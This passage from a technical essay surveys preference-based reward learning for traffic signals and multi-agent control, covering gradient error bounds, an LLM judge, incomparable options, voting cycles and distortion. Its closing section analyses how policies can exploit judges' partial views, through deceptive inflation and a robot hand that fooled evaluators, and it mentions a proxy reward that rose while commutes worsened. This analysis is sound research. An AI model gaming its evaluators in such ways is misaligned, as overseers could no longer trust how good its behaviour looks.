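With the grid's largest reward of 10, their formula makes Δ about 10⁻⁷⁶, which barely limits the estimates. A vote of 999 to 1 gives an estimated lead of 6.9, while a unanimous vote of 1,000 gives 176, so a single judge could change the estimate by a factor of 25. A city using the method would need a much tighter limit, which would make the estimates more stable but understate large leads.

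### How much the neighbourhood leaves out

Short records of a small neighbourhood omit some effects of a controller's actions. Dai and colleagues prove that, for each controller, the resulting error in the gradient is at most

$$\frac{BR\left[(H+1)\gamma^{H}+2\gamma^{k+1}\right]}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R is the largest possible reward and B limits how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. The error limit shrinks quickly as records get longer and neighbourhoods wider, which is the theoretical case for asking judges about only part of the network.

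At the settings of the grid test, with γ = 0.9, H = 20 and one hop, the bracket is 2.55 + 1.62 = 4.17, and the limit on the error is 417BR. But the true gradient can't be larger than BR/(1 − γ)², or 100BR, so estimating every gradient as zero would give an error of at most 100BR, less than a quarter of the method's limit. At these settings, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the neighbourhood's gradient resembles the true one.

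Longer records would not be enough to fix this, because the second term alone contributes 162BR at one hop. Even with unlimited records, the limit falls below 100BR only at six hops or more. In a row of four robots, three hops include every robot, but the second term still contributes 131BR because the formula does not include the size of the network.

The method can work well even if the limit is loose. On the grid, the robots affect each other so weakly that using one hop probably loses very little. But on congested roads, a queue at one junction can block the next, and neither the theorem nor the tests give much reason to expect one hop to be enough.

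### A language model as the judge

To address the cost of collecting answers, Zhao and colleagues asked a language model, gpt-4.1-nano, to compare pairs of traffic segments from their simulated four-way junction. A template describes each segment in words, including the current green phase, the density and queue in each lane, the number of vehicles that have just passed and the carbon they emitted. The model assesses both segments on each objective, compares them and outputs 1 or 2 for the better segment, or 0 for uncertainty or no difference.

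Three reward networks learn from the preference labels (1 or 2) through the Bradley-Terry model. At regular intervals during training, the program draws 5,120 random pairs and requests labels for the 1,024 on which the networks' predictions differ most. It then updates the networks and uses the new reward to rescore all the stored traffic.

One training run used about 20,000 answers and cost 10 to 20 US cents. On average, 44% of the answers were 0, and the researchers discarded these, leaving about 11,000. The method of choosing pairs may have raised that share, because networks tend to disagree about close cases. An answer of 0 can mean either "unsure" or "equal", and discarding it loses any information that an "unsure" carries.

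In Zhao and colleagues' first test, the instruction was to reduce emissions while keeping throughput the same or only marginally lower. For comparison, they also trained controllers on weighted sums of throughput and emissions, using nine different weights, and kept the best. Throughput was similar, but emissions were about 65 grams of carbon per second with the controller trained on the language model's answers and 60 with the weighted sum, so the hand-written scalar met the stated goal slightly better. The language model's controller still beat those trained on throughput alone or emissions alone.

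The gain from using comparisons is less effort, since they replaced a search over nine weights. They would reduce the effort further with more objectives. But the descriptions gave the language model the same two quantities that the weighted sum uses, so this test doesn't show that comparisons can capture anything a weighted sum leaves out.

The second test had equal traffic from all four directions, and only the instruction changed. When told to balance traffic, the controller served both roads almost equally. When told to prioritise the north-south road because of buses, it raised that road's share of throughput to 58%. When told to keep throughput high there because of possible emergency vehicles, it raised the share to 77%.

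Ordinary language can therefore steer the trade-off, but the user can't tell in advance how far a phrase will move it. In this simulation, 1,400 vehicles an hour arrived from north and south and another 1,400 from east and west. Because 77% of the vehicles it served came from north and south, the controller can have served at most about 420 an hour from east and west, which left nearly a thousand more waiting every hour. Someone who wanted a milder priority would have to try one wording after another, much as engineers try different weights.

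### One judge per agent

Mu and colleagues give each agent its own judge, so that no judge has to follow the whole team. They fit a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each judge's choices and train the team on the sum of these rewards. Their judges were hand-written scoring rules. One task simulates a three-stage phone production line, where the rule for the first stage weighs output against energy use and against overflowing buffers at that stage and the next. The team performed about as well as one trained on the true reward, which combines finished phones, overflows and energy. However, the researchers had to write three scoring rules that measure similar things to avoid writing that one reward.

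Mu and colleagues also compared their method with two that use a single judge for the whole team, and theirs did better. To imitate an overloaded person, they made the team's judge answer at random whenever the judges of individual agents disagreed. The comparison therefore assumes the weakness it was meant to measure. People may well struggle to judge a whole team, but only an experiment with people could show how much.

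Adding up the fitted rewards is also a problem because the method's guarantee assumes that every fitted reward has the same scale relative to the judge's true one. Suppose new timings save a minute of waiting at each of two junctions. One junction's judge prefers them 73% of the time and the other's 88% of the time, perhaps only because the second judge pays closer attention. The fitted reward for the new timings then exceeds that for the old ones by 1 at the first junction and 2 at the second, so the sum gives the second junction twice the weight of the first, a weighting that nobody chose and that may go unnoticed.

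### Who supplies the number

All three methods assume a scalar behind the choices. Dai and colleagues assume a discounted sum of local rewards, Zhao and colleagues a single fitted reward, and Mu and colleagues a true team reward plus one scalar for each agent. Good results with these methods therefore can't support the view that coordination has no scalar measure. If anything, they count against it, because they show that a fitted scalar works.

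Learning from comparisons mainly changes who sets the rate at which one objective is traded for another. A judge who chooses between segments implies how much carbon a vehicle's passage is worth, a rate similar to the one a designer would state openly in a weighted sum. The language model's answers, for example, reflect how it interpreted "marginally" in the phrase "only marginally reducing throughput".

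Learning from comparisons still helps a city that has trouble writing the reward down. Judges don't have to pick units or weights, so nobody can distort the result by measuring waits in seconds instead of minutes. A neural network can also learn that the tenth minute of a wait is worse than the first, if its input includes how long people have waited.

Judges can also catch mistakes during training. All three methods keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes, so judges see its latest behaviour. In the highway simulation where a car learned to stop on the ramp, the proxy reward kept rising while commutes got longer. A judge who saw the ramp could have objected as soon as the car began stopping there.

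Training directly on the answers also suits judges who compare whole records because, as Dai and colleagues point out, their update never needs a reward for each step. If judges scored each record by its longest wait, training on their votes would still push the controllers towards better average scores, although no Markov reward in the original state could express that goal. The published guarantee covers only sums of local rewards, but the update works for any single score of a record. The method therefore needs only a scalar evaluation of each outcome, which is a weaker requirement than a scalar reward at every step. It still relies on what is visible within a neighbourhood, so it would miss unfairness between the two ends of the five-junction road.

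### Asking people

In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues (2018) start from a coverage set of policies. Their program then asks the user questions to find the policy they like best. The user compares the policies' results on each objective, without having to watch the traffic. Engineers from the city of Amsterdam took part in the project, which is one of the few here that put such questions to people.

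The program keeps a running estimate of the user's utility for every possible result, and of the uncertainty in each estimate. After each answer, it asks about the option with the greatest expected improvement over the best one so far. It also assumes that improving a result on any objective never makes it worse overall, so it doesn't need to ask about that.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested several kinds of question. In the usual kind, the user compares two options, then compares the winner with a new one. If option a beats b, then c, then d, these three answers show that a is the best but not how the others rank. If the user instead places each new option in a ranked list, three comparisons (a over b, b over c and c over d) can give the whole order. Ranking produced better estimates of utility, and participants liked it best. However, finding the right place in a long list may take more effort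 than choosing between two options, even for the same number of comparisons.

The team then used the method in a project on traffic regulation with the municipality. This is much closer to what a city could manage than two million answers per update, because people choose among finished policies instead of guiding every step of training. The work shifts to computing the policies beforehand, which gets harder as the network grows.

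This approach also assumes that each user has a scalar utility. But the utility applies to a policy's average results and doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so it can express the minimum of expected totals, which no scalar reward can. The approach is limited more by the options it offers users. Zintgraf and colleagues build these options by mixing policies that are each best for some weighted sum. In the earlier example with three timing plans, the user would see plans A and C and mixtures of the two, but never plan B, which suits people who need every day to be acceptable.

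Work on robots among pedestrians uses the word "preference" more loosely. Chen and colleagues train their crowd robot on "social preferences" that come from a scripted rule, because they consider human answers costly and subjective. Of two segments, the preferred one is the one without a collision. If both or neither contain a collision, it is the one with more progress towards the goal, and time spent too close to pedestrians slightly weakens or strengthens the label.

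Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to their labels turns a strict priority into a finite weight. A segment that avoids a collision gets a 90% label, and one that makes more progress gets about 70%. These correspond to utility differences of 2.2 and 0.85, so avoiding a collision counts about 2.6 times as much as being ahead on progress, although the rule itself allows no amount of progress to make up for a collision. The labels also don't fit a single utility. If three collision-free segments advance 3, 2 and 1 metres with equal risk, the rule gives 70% for every pair, but in the model, 70% for each neighbouring pair implies 84% for the longest against the shortest.

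Other navigation studies did ask people, though for different purposes. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 participants viewed images marked with three or four possible paths and chose the one they would take. Their choices varied. The researchers asked a vision-language model the same question twelve times per image, and in most cases its two most frequent choices matched the paths that people favoured. This test is fairly easy to pass, since two paths picked at random would include any given path half to two-thirds of the time.

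In *RLSLM* (2025), people in virtual reality rated the comfort of trajectories from three navigation models on a five-point scale. The study's own model, which combines a rule-based account of how people walk with reinforcement learning, received the highest ratings with one pedestrian and with three. Having people rate finished controllers in this way would also suit traffic signals, because it needs far fewer answers from people than training does and doesn't depend on the reward that produced the controller.

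The result also depends on whose judgements the system learns from. In a blind test in *Learning to Tune Like an Expert* (2025), ten groups of participants shared a corridor with a robot, some as its users and others as pedestrians. Users and pedestrians gave different ratings for how well the robot's route matched expectations. The researchers attribute the difference to the experts, who had mainly the user in mind when they tuned the settings the robot learned from. Similarly, a traffic signal trained on comparisons from drivers alone could disadvantage pedestrians.

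## Incomparable options, disagreeing judges and partial views

The Bradley-Terry model, used to learn rewards from people's comparisons, assumes that a judge can rank any two options, that each judge's answers are consistent, and that answers pooled from many judges describe a single utility. Most methods for learning from comparisons also assume that judges see everything that matters. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and only some of the failures are arguments against scalar rewards.

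### Equal, unknown or incomparable

Suppose a judge compares two signal plans for a junction. Under the fast plan, drivers wait 30 seconds on average, but some wait as long as 150. Under the even plan, the average is 45 seconds and nobody waits more than 60. The judge says neither plan is better. This could mean that the plans are equally good, that the judge doesn't know enough to decide, or that the plans are incomparable.

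A small improvement to one plan, such as cutting the fast plan's average wait to 28 seconds while leaving its longest wait at 150 seconds, helps to tell these apart. If the original fast plan was exactly as good as the even plan, the improved version must be better than the even plan. A judge who still says that neither is better therefore did not consider the original two plans equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates this *small improvement argument* with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Making the legal career slightly better does not settle the choice.

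The same test also applies to votes. If judges pick the improved fast plan over the original 95% of the time, the difference in utility is 2.9 under the Bradley-Terry model. If they split evenly between the original fast plan and the even plan, the model predicts that 95% will prefer the improved fast plan to the even one. A result near 50% would contradict the model but would not prove incomparability, because people may find it easier to compare two similar plans than two very different ones.

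A judge who lacks relevant facts may also be unable to rank two plans, even after one is slightly improved. For example, a judge who doesn't know how many drivers face the 150-second wait may be unable to say which plan is better, even if one of them is. Supplying the missing facts and asking again tests whether ignorance is the reason.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe options that a judge cannot rank even when all the facts are known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". Derek Parfit thought that such options could be roughly equal, and Ruth Chang calls them "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that no options are incomparable, because every comparative expression in natural language implies that one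 of two things is at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reject one set of their arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*. The choice between vagueness, parity and incomparability matters little for training a controller, because on all three accounts a small improvement to one option can leave a well-informed judge undecided, whereas it always breaks a tie between two equal scalar utilities.

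Experiments suggest that some people lack a complete ranking. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), some participants could put off a decision and others had to choose. Those who could defer chose more consistently, and a model with consistent but incomplete preferences explained much of their behaviour better than a complete ranking did. However, deferral is ambiguous evidence of incomplete preferences, because earlier studies found that people defer more when options conflict and also when options are about equally attractive.

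### When a choice has to be made anyway

One could argue that the judge's reluctance to choose doesn't matter, because a junction has to run some plan. On this view, the plan the judge picks when forced is the preferred one, and enough of these choices give a ranking.

Danan explains in *Dissertation Abstract* that choices reveal preferences this directly only if the preferences are complete. A judge who has no preference between the even plan and either version of the fast plan might pick the even plan over the improved fast plan on Monday, and the original fast plan over the even plan on Tuesday. If we read these picks as a ranking, the original fast plan comes out above the improved one. *Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) shows that a richer record of choices can separate indifference from indecision. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou,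 2021) puts this into practice with 282 people, who could choose several gift-card bundles from each menu and, in one version, could decline to choose.

The argument from necessity still has some force, because a city without a settled ranking could replace the improved fast plan with the even plan, and later replace the even plan with the original fast plan. Each step is defensible, but the city ends up with a worse plan than it started with. A controller with a fixed scalar reward never makes such a sequence of changes, and any weighted sum with positive weights selects a plan that no other plan beats on both measures. Incomparability therefore doesn't imply that scalar rewards lead to bad plans, but it does mean that whoever sets the reward decides something the judges left open.

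### Four possible answers

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let judges answer that the first trajectory is better, that the second is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. Other methods usually discard "incomparable" answers, as Zhao and colleagues did with their language model's zeros. Drago and colleagues treat them as information about where objectives conflict.

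Each trajectory has a hidden utility for every objective. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first trajectory's leads on them, which are negative if it is behind. The four answers then have the scores

$$s_{\text{first}}=\tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},\quad s_{\text{second}}=-\tfrac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2},\quad s_{\text{equal}}=a,\quad s_{\text{incomp}}=b+c\,|\delta_1-\delta_2|$$

and the probability of an answer is e raised to its score, divided by the total for all four. The constants a and b set how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and c sets how strongly conflict between the objectives encourages the answer "incomparable". With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The table uses a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.4, with the fast plan as the first option.

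| Fast plan's lead (speed, evenness) | Fast better | Even better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | **95%** | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| (0, 0) | 10% | 10% | **71%** | 10% |
| (5, −5) | 2% | 2% | 12% | **85%** |
| (6, −5) | 2% | 1% | 8% | **89%** |

The last two rows reproduce the small improvement test. Making the fast plan faster leaves the judge as undecided as before.

This flexibility makes the model harder to fit. Fitting means minimising a loss, which for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The Bradley-Terry loss is *convex* in the utility difference, which means that any local minimum is also a global one, so a search that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a worse minimum. Drago and colleagues call a model suitable if each answer becomes the most likely one where it should, such as "equal" for identical utilities and "incomparable"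 for extreme conflict. They prove that with two or more objectives, no suitable model has a loss that is convex for every answer.

In the table, the loss for the answer "incomparable" is 0.16 at (5, −5) and, by symmetry, at (−5, 5), but it is 2.34 at their midpoint, (0, 0). A convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends, so this loss is not convex. A constant loss along this line would be convex, but then the other three probabilities could not change in the required way without breaking convexity.

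A search can therefore settle on a poor fit. Drago and colleagues prove a bound for such a fit, but it includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the best fit for two objectives, but the problem is open for three.

Even a perfect fit doesn't fully determine the utilities. The answers always determine the sum of a trajectory's utilities, up to a constant. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. With three or more, the answers depend only on the sum and spread of the leads, so many different utilities fit equally well. For example, a plan that leads by 2 on speed and trails by 1 on both evenness and comfort gets the same answers as one that trails by 2 on speed and leads by 1 on the others. This ambiguity weakens the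 guarantees for policies trained on the learned utilities. With two objectives, every policy that is best for some positive weighting of the learned utilities is Pareto-optimal. With three, this holds only approximately for lopsided weights, and with more than three, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal.

Judges' answers thus always determine a scalar, the plain sum. The first two answers also depend on that sum. At leads of (20, −1), the model gives a 75% chance that the judge prefers the fast plan, although that plan is worse on evenness. The model allows for incomparability but keeps a rate of exchange between objectives. It also attributes every answer of incomparability to conflict, so it would be wrong about a judge who answered that way because they were tired or poorly informed. Drago and colleagues illustrate the model on a small grid world rather than with human judges.

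### Inconsistent answers from one judge

A judge who compares every pair of options can still give answers that fit no ranking. Take three plans with average waits of 30, 34 and 38 seconds and maximum waits of 100, 80 and 60 seconds. Suppose a judge chooses the plan with the lower maximum wait if the maximums differ by more than 30 seconds, and otherwise the plan with the lower average. This judge prefers the first plan to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. No scalar utility can reproduce such a cycle. Researchers have studied whether people really have preferences of this kind since at least Amos Tversky's work in 1969, and *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) leaves the question open.

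The order of presentation can matter too, for example because the second record is fresher in memory, but this fault is easier to correct. If being shown second adds 0.5 to a plan's utility, judges pick the second of two equal plans 62% of the time. If half the judges see the pair in the opposite order, each plan's overall share returns to 50%.

This precaution is important in the method of Dai and colleagues, which runs the current policy first and the randomly shifted one second. If judges watched the records in that order, they would favour every shift. Because the shifts are random, this would add only noise, but a lot of it. With the earlier shift size of 0.1, the order effect alone would move the parameters by 5 times the random direction, compared with 4 times for a genuine 60% vote.

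### Majorities that go round in a circle

Cycles can also arise when every judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a city can choose long greens for the main road, priority for buses, or a calm plan that slows all traffic, and a third of the judges come from each of these groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Long greens | Bus priority | Calm |
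| Bus passengers | Bus priority | Calm | Long greens |
| Residents | Calm | Long greens | Bus priority |

Drivers and residents prefer long greens to bus priority, drivers and bus passengers prefer bus priority to the calm plan, and bus passengers and residents prefer the calm plan to long greens. Each plan therefore loses to another by two to one. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to equal numbers of votes on each pair would give all three plans the same score, and so predict an even split in every comparison.

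No scalar can reproduce these majorities either, but they may not be what the city should follow. They reflect how many people prefer each plan and ignore how much each group gains or loses. If drivers barely mind bus priority and bus passengers benefit greatly from it, total utility may favour that plan, and a ranking by total utility can't contain a cycle. Under the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted total is the only acceptable way to combine the groups, but pooled votes may not be enough to recover it.

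### What a fitted reward does with disagreement

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study preference data that leaves out something that affects the answers, such as who gave them. They prove that if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, a single fitted reward ranks options by the average share of votes they won against the alternatives, a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

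The Borda count can give too little weight to strong preferences. Suppose a new pedestrian crossing lowers each driver's utility by 1 unit and raises each pedestrian's by 10, and 80% of the judges are drivers. The average gain is 1.2 units, but if each judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, the crossing gets only 42% of the votes. A reward fitted to these votes gives the junction a higher score without the crossing.

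The ranking also depends on which options are compared. Suppose there are no residents among the judges, 60% are drivers and 40% are bus passengers, and all vote without error. Long greens win 60% of the votes against each rival. Bus priority wins 40% against long greens but 100% against the calm plan, for an average of 70%, so the fitted reward ranks it first. Without the calm plan, long greens would have come first. Drivers can also put long greens first by pretending to prefer the calm plan to bus priority, which cuts the average for bus priority to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this kind of incentive to misreport.

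A better method of fitting the reward can't solve the problem in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which option has the higher average utility. The fitted ranking is right if hidden differences affect all options in the same random way, but the crossing affects drivers and pedestrians in opposite ways.

The paper proposes fitting a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution is a sign that judges disagree. In a test on chatbot data, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation for helpfulness ratings alone, 77% for harmlessness ratings alone and 53% when the two were mixed. When each response was scored by the low end of its distribution, the model preferred the harmful answer on trick prompts 13% of the time, down from 25%, with little change in its accuracy on helpfulness. This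 cautious rule would not necessarily help the pedestrians, because the low utilities for the crossing come from drivers.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility such methods can lose. *Distortion* is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and β is the factor that turns utility differences into Bradley-Terry choices. If each person answers only one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below

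$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. More reliable judges make the worst case worse, because people who nearly always pick their favourite reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. With β = 5, suppose 20% of people get a utility of 1 from one special plan and 0 from every other plan, while the other 80% get 0 from the special plan and 0.1 from each of the others. The special plan has an average utility of 0.20, and every other plan has 0.08. Yet each plan wins almost exactly half of its comparisons with any other plan, so no one can identify the special plan from the votes.

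A fitted reward can do worse than this minimum, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. If the new policy must also stay close to an existing one, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. The average utility that these methods fail to find is itself a scalar, so these results cast doubt on recovering it from anonymous votes, not on its existence. Many answers from the same person would reveal how strong that person's preferences are, but not on a scale shared with other people.

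### Choosing a policy without a utility

Social choice theory offers a way to choose from majority votes even when they form a cycle. Two imaginary players each propose a policy, and judges compare the results. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi'}\;\Pr(\pi\text{ is preferred to }\pi')$$

In the cycle of three plans, the solution is to use each plan a third of the time, because no plan or mixture can then win more than half of the votes against that mix. Voting theorists call such a solution a *maximal lottery*, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it a von Neumann winner. It exists even when preferences are not transitive, and the paper's method does not fit a utility. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion models, with a penalty that keeps both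 players close to a reference policy.

The same approach extends to trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a proof that finding such a policy reduces to a multi-agent problem with ordinary numerical rewards. Training therefore still uses numerical rewards, but they depend on the rival policy and aren't a fixed measure of quality.

Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when the policy has to stay close to a reference. But it can't account for how strong people's preferences are. With 60% drivers and 40% bus passengers, it always selects long greens, because that plan wins a majority against both rivals, even if the bus passengers have far more to lose. If the solution is a mixture and a city follows it by changing plans from day to day, each group gets its least favourite plan on a third of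 the days.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the guarantee from the whole population to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. Their policy can give people different options depending on their groups. Using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, they reduced the distortion for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08. This works for coffee because each person can have a different cup. But drivers, pedestrians and bus passengers at a junction share one signal plan, so a city could vary the plan by district or time of day but not by person.

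### Queues that the judge can't see

A judge with clear preferences can still reward the wrong behaviour if part of the system is out of view. Suppose a camera covers one junction but not the street that feeds it. Under the current plan, 12 cars wait in view and 4 on the hidden street. A new plan holds cars back, leaving 5 in view and 15 on the hidden street. The total rises from 16 to 20, but a judge who assumes the hidden street always holds 4 cars estimates that it has fallen to 9 and votes for the new plan.

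*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem by giving the judge a belief about what happened, based on what is visible. Standard training then maximises how good the behaviour looks to the judge, which can go wrong in two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better because the judge overestimates it more, as with the hidden queue. In *overjustification*, the policy gives up real performance to correct the judge's underestimate of it. If the judge wrongly suspects a long queue on the hidden street, for example, a signal might waste green time on that street to send its cars past the camera.

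They prove that when the situation fully determines what the judge sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults relative to a truly best policy that doesn't look best. This can happen even if the controller doesn't intend to deceive. People have made such misjudgments in practice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp.

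Dai and colleagues propose showing judges only a neighbourhood, which creates the same risk. On the five-junction road with 1-hop neighbourhoods, the judges for junction 2 see junctions 1 to 3. If longer greens at junction 2 send traffic through junction 3 into a queue at junction 4, those judges see only an improvement. The judges for junction 4 see the queue but have no vote on junction 2.

If the designer knows what the judge believes, training can account for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated judges in four toy cases where standard training failed, and the method found the best policy in three. They attribute one success to luck, because the judges' answers did not contain enough information to determine the right policy. If two situations always look the same to a judge, training can learn only an average of their values from the judge's answers.

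Lang and Forré simplify the task by describing beliefs as amounts of a few features instead of complete histories. For example, the features could be the visible queue and the hidden queue. If the judge always believes that the hidden queue is 4 cars, no number of votes can show how much the judge minds it. If some comparisons include a report of the hidden queue, the judge's beliefs about it vary, and the votes show how much it matters to the judge. In general, the ambiguity disappears when the judge's beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Lang and Forré suggest building models of such beliefs from large pre-trained models, but have not tested this.

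Traffic engineers can more simply use a detector to count the cars on the hidden street. A hand-written reward can include that count, and a city that prefers comparisons can show the count to the judge next to the video.
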